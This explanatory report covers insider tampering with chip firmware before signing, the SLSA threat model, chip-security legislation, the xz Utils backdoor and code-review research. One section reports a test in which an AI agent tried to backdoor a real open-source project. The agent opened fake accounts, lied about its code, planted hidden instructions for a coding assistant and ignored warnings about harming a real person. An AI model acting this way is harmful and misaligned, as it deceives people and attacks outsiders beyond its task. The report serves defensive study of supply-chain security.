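# Insider subversion of firmware code before it is signed

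## From source code to signed chip firmware

Firmware is the low-level software that a device stores in its own memory and runs to start and control its hardware. An AI chip has a lot of firmware, which sets up the memory, adjusts voltages and clock speeds, protects the chip's cryptographic keys and responds to commands from the host computer. Manufacturers keep changing this code for years after they sell the chip, so the chip needs a way to distinguish their updates from anyone else's. Manufacturers usually provide this through code signing, which means attaching a cryptographic signature to the finished file. The chip then uses a start-up check called secure boot to reject firmware without a valid signature.

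Signing works well against outsiders. If someone alters the file on its way to a data centre, the signature becomes invalid and the chip will not run the altered file. Signing works much less well against an insider, a person with legitimate access to the source code, the build system or the release process. An insider can add a planted flaw, which is malicious logic put into a program on purpose, whether as an obvious backdoor or as something that looks like an ordinary bug. If the insider does this before the manufacturer signs the file, the signature covers the planted flaw too.

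Some organisations guard the signing step with dual control, a rule that no single person can complete a sensitive act. The second person adds only limited protection, because the program can be altered in many ways before it reaches the two of them.

### One release, stage by stage

Suppose a chipmaker is preparing an update that corrects how a data-centre chip answers a query about its location. Companies divide the work differently, but the stages follow much the same order everywhere.

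An engineer, the author of the change, copies the current source code from the version-control system (a database of every past state of the code), edits it and submits the difference as a proposal. The author can put anything into the proposal but cannot change anything outside it, and the system records the proposal under the author's account. Some of the surrounding code usually comes from other companies or volunteer projects, which have their own authors.

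An engineer other than the author then examines the proposed change before the project accepts it, a step called code review. In most set-ups the reviewer can comment on the proposal, ask for changes and approve it, but cannot edit it. A reviewer can still let a bad change through or press an honest author towards a weaker design. The reviewer reads source text and never sees the file that the chip will run.

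After approval, a release maintainer merges the change into the shared code and later picks the exact revision to release. The maintainer can leave out a security fix, pick the wrong revision or, where the rules allow exceptions, merge code that nobody reviewed. The administrator of the version-control system sets these rules, deciding which parts of the code need approval, whose approval counts and who may override the requirement. An administrator can also briefly suspend a rule or create an account. Secretly rewriting the revision history is harder, because common systems derive each revision's identifier partly from the previous one, so anyone with an older copy can notice that the identifiers no longer match.

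The next step is the build, the automated process that turns source code into the file a device runs. A server fetches the chosen revision together with a compiler, libraries, settings and scripts, and produces machine code with a header that gives the version number and the intended chip. The build engineer maintains this system. Changing a script or compiler setting, or substituting a library, can alter the finished file without changing the source that the reviewer approved. Few people read the machine code, which is long and hard to follow.

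Test engineers load the file onto sample boards and check that the chip starts, keeps its speed and answers the location query correctly. They can weaken a test or change what counts as a pass, though they normally don't work on the file itself. Even a test that nobody has tampered with covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, so it will miss a planted flaw that stays inactive until it receives one unusual input.

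The release system now computes a hash of the file, a short value that changes if even one bit of the file changes. With SHA-384, a common choice, the hash is 48 bytes long whatever the size of the firmware. The release system usually sends only the hash to the signing system, so whoever controls the step that computes or submits the hash decides which file gets signed. The person at the signing system sees only 96 hexadecimal characters and can't tell from them what the firmware does.

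The private signing key typically sits in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant machine that produces signatures without releasing the key. One operator, or two under dual control, approves the request to sign the firmware's hash, and the module returns the signature. The operators can approve the wrong hash or withhold approval from the right one, but they cannot change the firmware, because any change would give a different hash.

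Finally, the chipmaker publishes the file with its signature, and the data centre that owns the chip installs it. When the chip next starts, it first runs a few instructions that the manufacturer fixed in read-only memory. These compute the hash of the new firmware and use a public key, also fixed in the chip, to check the signature. If the check succeeds, the firmware runs and often checks the next piece of software in the same way. The data centre's staff can postpone the update, but the chip will not run it if they modify it.

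### The insiders

This sequence involves five roles: author, reviewer, build engineer, release maintainer and administrator. The roles matter more than job titles because in a small firmware team the same engineer may write one change, approve a colleague's and repair the build scripts. Each additional role that an engineer takes on removes a check that another person would have supplied. A reviewer checks an author's changes, but a build engineer may have no reviewer if the company reviews its product code carefully and its build scripts hardly at all. An administrator can change the conditions under which everyone else works.

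An outsider can become an insider. The attacker behind the 2024 xz backdoor was an outside contributor to a volunteer project who earned a maintainer's rights. Stealing credentials is a quicker way to get similar access, since the version-control system cannot distinguish an engineer from a stranger using the engineer's account. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard for protecting source code and builds from tampering, mentions insider threats and compromised accounts together as ways code can change after a security scan.

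The company that produces the firmware can itself be the insider. Other insiders act against their employer's wishes, and the employer's procedures can in principle catch them. When the company wants the planted flaw, the author, reviewer and signer may all be following instructions. SLSA's definition of source integrity requires that a revision "represents the intent of the producer", so a backdoor that management ordered would satisfy that part of the definition. The standard can reduce insider risk within an organisation that the user already trusts, but it explicitly offers no solution to a malicious producer of closed-source software, which includes most chip firmware. A government that relies on such firmware to enforce a rule on the company's own customers has reason to ask whether the company wants the rule to work.

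Chipmakers are also natural targets for foreign intelligence services, which may try to recruit or place an employee. In late 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opened posts for a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice president for global intelligence and national security (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*). Nvidia presented the expansion of its compliance programs as oversight of how customers buy, deploy and access its technology, and did not tie it to the security of its firmware releases.

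### What a valid signature proves

The check at start-up is simple enough to write down. Let *m* be the firmware file, *H* the hash function, *sk* the private signing key and *pk* the matching public key in the chip. The manufacturer computes

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*m*))

and distributes *m* together with *s*. The chip receives some file *m′*, which may or may not be the original, and runs it only if

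Verify(*pk*, *H*(*m′*), *s*) = true.

If the hash function and the signature scheme are sound, a successful check establishes only that somebody able to use *sk* approved this hash and that *m′* is identical to the file that was hashed. The signature does not identify the employee who approved the request, because the key belongs to the company.

The formula takes the finished file *m* as input and includes nothing about the source code, the reviewer, the compiler or the purpose of any instruction in the file. A chip that checks the signature correctly will therefore run a planted flaw along with the rest of the program. The signature also does not show that the file is current. An old release with a known hole still has a valid signature, so many chips add rollback protection, a counter that stops the chip from running firmware older than a set version.

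Attestation, in which a device signs a statement about which firmware it is running, has the same gap. A remote inspector can check that the hash in that statement matches the hash of the official release. If the official release contains the planted flaw, the hashes still match and the check does not reveal the flaw.

Insider subversion of code before signing is a different problem from theft or misuse of the signing key, which code-signing precautions mostly address. A thief who copies the key, or an operator who abuses access to it, can sign a file that never went through the company's release process. The company can detect this if it finds a signed file in circulation that matches no release in its records. It can then revoke the key and issue another, if the chips allow that. Hardware security modules and dual control both make key theft and misuse harder.

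Subverting firmware before it is signed leaves no extra signed file. The key never leaves its module, the operators approve the hash that the release system gave them, and the log of signatures matches the list of releases. Revoking the key would accomplish little, because the company would use the next key to sign firmware built from the same source code. The company has to find the flaw, remove it from the source or the build system, publish a new release and stop its chips from running the old one.

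### Where tampering can occur

The current version of the standard, SLSA 1.2, appeared in November 2025. Earlier versions concentrated on the build. Version 1.2 added a Source Track, which sets requirements for writing, reviewing and managing source code, the stages where most of the insiders described above work.

SLSA distinguishes source integrity from build integrity. Source integrity means that the revision reflects what the producer intended, it went through the expected processes, and nobody modified it after acceptance. Build integrity means that the package is built from the correct, unmodified sources according to the producer's recipe, and nobody modifies it between stages. The specification sorts threats into stages A to I and gives a known case for each.

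| Stage | Where tampering occurs | Example in SLSA |
|---|---|---|
| A | Producer | SpySheriff: a company offered malicious software as anti-spyware |
| B | Authoring and reviewing | SushiSwap: a contractor with repository access pushed a change that redirected cryptocurrency |
| C | Source code management | PHP: an attacker broke into the project's code server and inserted two malicious changes |
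| D | External build parameters | The Great Suspender: the published program did not come from its stated source |
| E | Build process | SolarWinds: an implant on the build platform added malicious behaviour to each build |
| F | Artifact publication | Codecov: an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file |
| G | Distribution channel | Package mirrors: a researcher ran mirrors that could have served malicious packages |
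| H | Package selection | Browserify: an attacker uploaded a malicious package under a similar name |
| I | Usage | Default credentials: an attacker could use them to reach sensitive data |

In a firmware release, the signature is normally added after stage E and before the file leaves the company. Secure boot is then a strong defence at G, because a tampered copy fails the check, and a fairly strong one at H, because a lookalike file from another party lacks the manufacturer's signature. At F, the chip rejects a file swapped in after signing, but if somebody swaps the file before the release system computes the hash, the signature covers the substitute. The chip's signature check offers no protection against subversion at stages A to E, which come before signing.

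SLSA proposes other measures for those earlier stages. Two-person review could have caught the SushiSwap change. Provenance, a signed record of which source, tools and steps produced a file, would have exposed the mismatch in the Great Suspender case, and the standard's higher build levels make that record harder for an intruder on the build platform to forge. Dual control at signing also involves two people, but they approve a hash rather than read the source change that contains the planted flaw.

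SLSA has limits that matter particularly for firmware. Its principle of trusting code rather than individuals is meant to stop a trusted individual from tampering with source code after committing it. Reviewers still have to find any flaw planted in the commit itself. SLSA also does not assess whether developers followed secure coding practices, so a program with impeccable provenance can contain a deliberate flaw that looks like a careless mistake. A product's SLSA level does not cover its components unless someone applies the standard to each one. Two further tracks, for the build environment and for dependencies, were still in development when version 1.2 came out.

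### Governance firmware and the Chip Security Act

Governance firmware is chip firmware that enforces or reports on a rule about how the chip is used. The rule may be a licence limit, as in the Offline Licensing design, under which a chip would lose functionality without an up-to-date licence, or it may restrict where the chip can be. In one common proposal for checking location, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its own key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away, and in practice closer, since real networks are slower than light. The result can be trusted only as far as the firmware that protects the key. A chip's owner ordinarily wants the firmware to work and will complain if it does not, but an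 owner who wants to evade a licence limit or a location check would benefit from a flaw that somebody else had planted, and so would have little reason to report it.

The main bill in the United States is the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to be able to show that advanced AI chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026, but it had not become law as of early December 2026. The revision moved the deadline for the first mechanisms from 180 days after enactment to one year, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical blog post by a writer without legal training.

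The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress reliably passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version would include it. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his approval on December 3. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described this as the last approval the measure needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), relaying Politico, also called the endorsement significant. No final text had appeared by December 4, when Faisal wrote that congressional leaders might release the package within days.

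The nearest thing to a detailed text from the House negotiations is an amendment that Representative Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June. The final wording may differ. His amendment defines a chip security mechanism as one that relies on software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and lists several that would qualify:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site;
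- periodic statements by a reliable company that it can account for all the chips (the amendment calls these attestations, though they come from a company and not from a device);
- location checks by timed signals to a trusted server, using secure software or firmware;
- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce finds convincing.

So the amendment would permit governance firmware without requiring it. It does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing, so its emphasis is on reporting a chip's location rather than disabling the chip. It also does not direct the Secretary to mandate any location check that needs physical changes to hardware, so a company that chose the signal-based option would probably implement it in software or firmware on existing chip designs.

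Whether companies can do this has been disputed. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the mandates. Foster said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia has since voluntarily taken a step in this direction. On November 30 it announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing power, to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which Faisal says can track processors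 for US government audits.

The Huizenga amendment's provisions on tampering mainly concern what happens after export. The amendment would allow a rule requiring companies to report evidence of attempts to disable, spoof or circumvent a mechanism, and it would require the Secretary to estimate within two years the cost of defeating stronger mechanisms on a large scale. It also provides for consultation with experts in firmware security. It sets no requirements for how a chipmaker reviews, builds or signs the firmware that performs the check.

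## How a malicious contributor gained trust: the xz Utils backdoor

xz Utils is a set of open-source programs for compressing files. Linux systems use it to pack software updates and even the kernel, the core of the operating system. Lasse Collin designed its file format with others between 2005 and 2008 and then maintained the project for over a decade, mostly alone and without pay. In February and March 2024 the project published two releases containing a backdoor, which would have let an attacker run any command on an affected server without logging in. The person who planted the backdoor was by then an official maintainer of xz and signed both releases in that role.

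The attacker took more than two years to get that far. The project's developers worked in public, so their dated emails, proposed changes and revisions are still available. A similar case inside a company would rarely give outsiders this much to study.

### From first patch to maintainer

"Jia Tan", presumably a pseudonym, first appeared on the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021, submitting a small file of text-editor settings. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) describes that patch and the next few as harmless even in retrospect. One of them fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds, which give an identical file when other people repeat them. Collin accepted Jia Tan's first change into the code on 7 February 2022.

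That spring, newly arrived accounts began to complain. On 22 April "Jigar Kumar" objected that one of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting, although Collin had accepted four others. In May "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of the library. Collin apologised for his slowness and wrote that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in the future. On 7 June Kumar wrote that there would be no progress "until there is new maintainer". Collin answered the next day that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and reminded the mailing list that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Two weeks later Ens sympathised, told him to be aware of his limits and asked why he did not hand the project over. By 29 June Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

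The accounts that complained were probably fake. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of their addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, not even in leaked data. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) counted eight new participants on the mailing list during this period, on top of 29 earlier ones, and six of the eight were active only then. They found no direct link between the suspicious accounts and Jia Tan. If the complaints were staged, they were well chosen, because they were partly true. Collin was overloaded and a competent volunteer was offering to help, so nobody had to ask him to skip a security check.

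Jia Tan gained permissions in small steps. From 30 November 2022 the project's address for bug reports forwarded to both Collin and Jia Tan, and a month later Jia Tan was merging changes directly into the code. Collin built version 5.4.1 in January 2023, and Jia Tan built the next version in March. In January 2024 the project's website moved to the code-hosting service GitHub, on pages that Jia Tan controlled. Sources disagree about who set up the project's GitHub organisation. Przymus and Durieux write that Jia Tan did so in December 2022, while Cox writes that it already existed when Jia Tan joined that October. Collin kept sole control of his original website and its copy of the code, which helped when he later had to rebuild the project.

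### What the signature covered

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added several binary files to the project's test data. These files contained most of the backdoor in disguised form. Version 5.6.0 came out the next day, and version 5.6.1 followed on 9 March with a revised backdoor.

Projects like xz release their source code as a compressed archive. GitHub generates one automatically from the repository, the public store of the code. Many C projects also publish a second archive, which a maintainer prepares on a personal computer and which contains extra build scripts. In the second archives for xz 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, one build script contained malicious changes that were not in the repository. When a Linux distribution built the library from one of these archives, the script extracted the backdoor from the test files and added it to the finished library. Anyone who built from the repository got the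 test files without the script, and Collin's *XZ Utils backdoor* (2024) describes the files as harmless in that state.

Jia Tan created and signed both archives. Anyone who checked the signatures would have correctly concluded that the archives came from a maintainer of the project and that nobody had altered them since. On the day the backdoor became public, Liguori (2024), in *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma*, warned that the malicious individual clearly had access to the signing key, and advised against trusting even older archives. Collin stated that he and Jia Tan had each signed their own archives, which narrowed the problem to those with Jia Tan's signature. Signing releases was part of a maintainer's job, so the attacker had not stolen or misused a key.

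The signature may even have led careful users to the backdoor. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the archives GitHub generates carry no developer's signature. A distributor who insisted on a signed copy would therefore have taken the malicious archive, when the unsigned one would have been safe. Dual control would hardly have helped, because even a second signer who looked beyond the hash and compared the archive with the repository would have expected to find extra build scripts.

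### Why the existing checks did not stop the release

xz had some code review, but by 2024 Jia Tan could merge changes without anyone else's approval. The binary test files were also a poor subject for review. A note in the project, written long before Jia Tan arrived, explained that many of these files were made by hand and that there was no better source code for them than the files themselves.

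Collin did see other parts of the preparation. In June 2023 an account named "Hans Jansen" proposed a change that made a routine calculation slightly faster. Collin reworked it, Jia Tan merged it, and the backdoor later depended on it. Then, on 28 February 2024, a change with a subtle typing error switched off a security feature in the xz program. The project's history lists Collin as its committer, and Cox thinks he probably missed the error. So an honest, expert second reader accepted both suspect changes. The speed improvement may have been worth accepting on its merits, and the typing error looked like a slip.

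The automated tests included OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs programs on huge numbers of unusual inputs to find errors. In March 2023, with Collin's approval, Jia Tan became the project's contact there. In July, Jia Tan asked Google to leave the new speed feature out of the tests because it was incompatible with one of the checking tools. An automated check labelled the request ready to merge because it came from a registered contact who had contributed to xz, and Google soon accepted it. A Google engineer later explained that developers decide which parts of their project the service tests.

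Another automated check did detect a problem. From 4 March 2024, users of Red Hat's Linux distributions saw errors from Valgrind, a tool that watches how a program uses memory. The errors came from the backdoor's entry point, and Jia Tan had to explain them. On 8 March Jia Tan published a supposed fix that Cox calls "a misdirection, but an effective one". The next day Jia Tan made the real fix by replacing the two test files that held the attack code, and said that the new versions would be easier to reproduce.

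The last barrier was packaging by distributions such as Debian and Fedora, whose own maintainers decide when to adopt a new version and build it themselves. They normally built from whatever archive the project offered. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing server software depends on. Only 10 used the archive generated directly from the repository. The researchers could not trace the origin of nine others, and the rest relied on separately prepared archives or a different distribution channel.

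Packagers also came under pressure. Three days after 5.6.0 came out, Jia Tan began emailing a Fedora developer about an update. "Hans Jansen" returned on 25 March to ask Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and more unfamiliar accounts wrote in support. Debian adopted it two days later.

### How Andres Freund found it

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins through ssh, the standard program for reaching a server remotely, were using a lot of processor time on a pre-release version of Debian. In the disclosure that Liguori quoted, Freund reported that a refused login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoored library, compared with 0.3 seconds before. He had also seen Valgrind errors. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, then traced the fault to the xz project's own releases. He alerted Debian and a private list of distributors on 28 March and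 published his findings the next day, adding that he was not a security researcher.

By then the backdoor had reached the development versions of Debian and Fedora, and the beta of Fedora 40. It had hardly reached stable releases, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it. They believe the attacker timed the work for Red Hat's next commercial release, which came out on 30 April, about a month after Freund discovered the backdoor.

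A change to systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux machines, might have defeated the attack without anyone noticing the backdoor. ssh does not use xz itself, but several distributions had modified it to work with systemd, whose library did. On 29 February a developer proposed cutting the link between that library and xz to reduce unnecessary dependencies, and the systemd project accepted the change on 5 March. The change had not yet reached the affected distributions when Freund found the backdoor. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that the attacker knew of the plan and hurried because of it.

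Cleaning up took far longer than discovering the backdoor. Debian returned to an older version of xz within a day, then shut down its build machines to reinstall them in case the backdoor had reached them. GitHub suspended Collin's account along with Jia Tan's and restored Collin's on 2 April. Collin then had to review almost three years of contributions, and found eight malicious commits (recorded sets of changes). He published clean releases on 29 May.

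### Which defences would have helped

Lins and colleagues wrote within weeks of the disclosure and described their assessment as preliminary. Their most obvious proposal is to require a second person's approval for every change. Jia Tan would then have had to show Collin the test files, but Collin already trusted Jia Tan and could not have learned anything useful by reading them. The rule might have made the attacker more careful without stopping the attack.

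Two related proposals address this kind of attack much better. Distributions could build directly from the repository, or an automated service could prepare the release archive from instructions stored there. Either change would have forced Jia Tan to put the malicious build script in the repository, where anyone could have read it. Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository on the day Freund raised the alarm. Reproducible builds would not have been enough, because independent parties building from the same compromised archive would get the same compromised program.

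Lins and colleagues also suggest a transparency log, a public record of every release that lets developers notice when somebody else publishes a release in their name. The log alone would not have exposed the xz backdoor, since Jia Tan would have logged the releases. If each entry had also named the exact source revision, and outsiders could have rebuilt the archive from it, they would have found that the two did not match.

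Lins and colleagues also suggest that a project could ask for proof of identity before it promotes a contributor, as Debian does by having its package maintainers meet in person. They concede that an attacker can steal an identity or pay somebody to use theirs. They also recommend paying maintainers, who would then have more time for review and would cost more to bribe. Money might have helped Collin in 2022, when he handed over responsibility largely because he was overburdened.

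Przymus and Durieux had another year and more evidence, including 1,020 commits and 307 mailing list messages. Most of Jia Tan's contributions were documentation and translations, which brought steady credit and attracted little scrutiny. Jia Tan also answered users' questions, announced releases and reviewed other people's code reasonably well. Przymus and Durieux propose tools to track how a contributor's skills and involvement change over time, and they name rapid changes in expertise and an unusual amount of time spent on a project as possible warning signs. They admit that such behaviour is often indistinguishable from that of a skilled and enthusiastic volunteer.

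Their figures suggest that a simple filter would work badly. In the second half of 2023, 24 developers interacted with the project, and 19 of them had created their GitHub accounts before 2021. A rule that flagged newer accounts would have picked out five people. It might have flagged the contributor of the speed feature, whose account was recent and who stopped contributing soon afterwards. Cox finds it telling that this person reappeared in 2024 to promote the backdoored version, but Przymus and Durieux still consider it unclear whether the contribution was part of the attack. If researchers cannot settle that with the whole history available, a maintainer could hardly have done so in 2023. A project that turned away everyone who resembled Jia Tan would also lose much of the help it needs. The attack is therefore a reason to control how a project turns its source into a release rather than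 try to judge contributors' intentions. Lins and colleagues expect, however, that attackers would still have other routes even if projects adopted all their suggestions.

### An AI agent's attempt in July 2026

Przymus and Durieux warned that language models could make this kind of credibility easier to build. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real project through social pressure, though it did not spend years earning trust first.

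The agents' security challenge was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

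AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits, but agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. AISI acknowledges that its choices partly enabled the behaviour and says it does not know how likely the behaviour would be elsewhere.

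In the most serious run, Mythos 5 treated myNetwork, a small open-source project, as a way into the simulated network because the developer's email domain matched one in the test system's records. It opened a GitHub account and submitted a change containing malicious code. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours. By comparison, Jia Tan's first backdoored release of xz Utils came almost 28 months after the first patch.

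A student at the University of Texas at Dallas, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer that the change was malicious. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent responded by rewriting its code to look harmless, claiming that the malicious part was left over from private testing and continuing to urge the maintainer to accept the change. The agent then used a second account to pose as a user who had reviewed the code and found it helpful. Demir did not realise that he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer refused the change.

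AISI found out separately on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But the attempt had been under way since 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* (2026).

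AISI and Anthropic published follow-up investigations on 23 October. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. They edited the summary that the agent used to track its work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

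They then built 100 other simulated challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models ranged from 0% to 8%, with Anthropic's newer ones at 1% or less. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of samples that the results it was receiving were fabricated. The newer Anthropic models also recognised more often that their behaviour was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

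Mythos 5 failed with myNetwork partly because it had skipped the slow work of earning the maintainer's trust. The maintainer didn't know it, and it had no right to merge anything, so the maintainer could simply refuse. Nobody has documented an agent that first spends months on translations and bug fixes, but an agent would find it much easier to sustain the patient effort that made the xz attack hard for people.

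### What applies to a chipmaker

A chipmaker knows who its engineers are and can dismiss or sue them. Lins and colleagues consider this a weak deterrent, because a competent attacker will leave room for an innocent explanation. An engineer with Jia Tan's record would probably have passed a probation period and been promoted. A background check at hiring cannot reveal that somebody bribed or threatened the engineer three years later. Przymus and Durieux expect such long campaigns to be hard to detect in companies as well as in volunteer projects.

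Having more staff helps if the company divides the work among them. By early 2024 Jia Tan could merge code, influence what the automated tests covered, explain away the errors those tests reported, prepare the release archive and sign it. A chipmaker can give these jobs to different people and make sure that the author of a change is never the only one to investigate an alarm about it. A small firmware team may not have enough people for that.

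Fake users on a mailing list would have less influence over a company, where managers decide who gets access. Pressure there is more likely to come from a release deadline or a large customer waiting for a fix, and an insider could exploit either without fake users.

Some contributors never go through the chipmaker's hiring process. An attacker can start in a volunteer project whose code ends up in the firmware, much as Jia Tan used xz to reach ssh. Hiring checks don't cover AI coding assistants either. During the July incident, Mythos 5 also left hidden instructions in a second project for the coding assistant that the project's developer used. An engineer's assistant may be able to change whatever the engineer can, and an employment check on the engineer does not show what instructions the assistant will follow.

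The biggest difference between xz and a chipmaker's closed firmware is who can inspect the code. Freund could compare the xz archive with the public repository, and others joined in as soon as he published. Przymus and Durieux counted 322 people who interacted with the project after the disclosure, only five of whom had been active in the months before. Lins and colleagues see this as a major strength of open source, and they report that many of the experts who analysed the case believe similar attacks are possible in closed-source products. A chipmaker's customers usually receive a binary without the source. They might notice a delay like the one Freund saw, but they would have little to compare the file with, and some would rather keep quiet about it. The chipmaker would have to check its releases against its own source code, using people who do not rely on the release maintainer for information.

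## What code reviewers miss

A chipmaker whose customers cannot inspect its firmware depends heavily on its own code review. Review is normally the only stage when a second engineer reads a change's source code before release, so it offers the best chance of noticing a planted flaw while it is still a few lines of readable text. Since at least 2013, researchers have measured how well reviewers do, usually by giving programmers code with known security flaws and counting how many they notice.

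In an experiment published that year, researchers hired 30 developers to search a small web application for vulnerabilities, weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, and no developer found them all. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that didn't exist, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater readiness to report problems.

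### Reviewers rarely look for security flaws

Those 30 developers knew they were looking for security problems. An engineer reviewing an ordinary firmware change also has other concerns, such as whether the code works and whether colleagues can maintain it. To test reviewers in that frame of mind, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues told participants only that the study was about improving code review (*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, 2021).

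The 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, each reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. The code used outside input without checking it, a mistake that reviewers can spot without great security expertise. For 80 participants, this mistake allowed SQL injection, a standard textbook example in which a program inserts a user's text directly into a database command, so the user can alter the command. The other 66 received code that failed to check the range of a number, so a user could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative one.

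Of the 80 participants given the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it. Only 14 of the 66 given the unchecked number (21%) found it. Braz and colleagues describe the gap as "seven times more likely", but this is an odds ratio. The odds are the number of people who found the flaw divided by the number who missed it, so the ratio is 52/28 divided by 14/52, or 6.9. In terms of probability, participants were about three times as likely to find the SQL injection. Both mistakes have the same cause and much the same remedy, so many participants probably recognised a familiar pattern without asking what each input could do.

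The researchers then revealed that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and invited the 80 people who had missed it to look again. Sixty still missed it. The warning helped 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number. Carelessness does not fully explain this, because about half of each group found an ordinary programming error that Braz and colleagues had inserted to check that people were taking the task seriously.

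A follow-up experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested whether a simple instruction would help. Its 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code for registering website users. The code had two flaws: it could write a user's password to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm attackers learned to break long ago. One group received no special instructions. The other three were told to look for security problems, and two of those also received a checklist.

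| Instructions | Participants | Found the logged password | Found the outdated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 | 7 |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 | 25 |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 | 20 |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist for this code | 41 | 19 | 28 |

The researchers report that participants with security instructions had eight times the odds of finding a flaw. Across both flaws, reviewers without instructions made 12% of the possible discoveries, and those with only the instruction, without a checklist, made 54%. Neither checklist significantly improved on this, even though the researchers had tailored the shorter one to the code and its two flaws. The only person who noticed the logged password without prompting worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about this kind of mistake.

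A chipmaker could apply this result with little effort by telling reviewers which parts of the firmware enforce a licence limit or a location check, and asking them to review those parts for security. It should still expect them to miss many flaws, since the reviewers who were told to look for security problems overlooked nearly half of them.

*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) helps explain the size of the effect. It reports a survey of 182 practitioners, 105 of whom worked on security-sensitive software. Nine mentioned security when asked which issues they focused on during review, but 111 said they always considered it when asked about it directly. Most of their employers expected them to check for security problems, but 122 respondents received no acknowledgement for doing so.

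Reviewers also seem to get little practice at recognising security defects. *SecureReviewer* (2025) cites an analysis of 430,000 review comments from open-source communities in which security defects accounted for less than 1% of the discussion. That figure doesn't show how many defects reviewers missed, because most changes contain none.

### Which flaws get through

These experiments used short pieces of unfamiliar code, and mistakes had no real consequences. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) studied real reviews in Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's ChromeOS. The project requires review of every change. From 404,878 reviews between March 2011 and March 2019, the researchers identified 516 in which a reviewer had caught a security defect. They also traced known defects back to 374 reviews that had let them through.

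The researchers assembled the two groups separately, so the totals do not give an overall detection rate. Defects that nobody has yet found appear in neither group. The comparison is more useful for showing which kinds of defect reviewers tend to catch:

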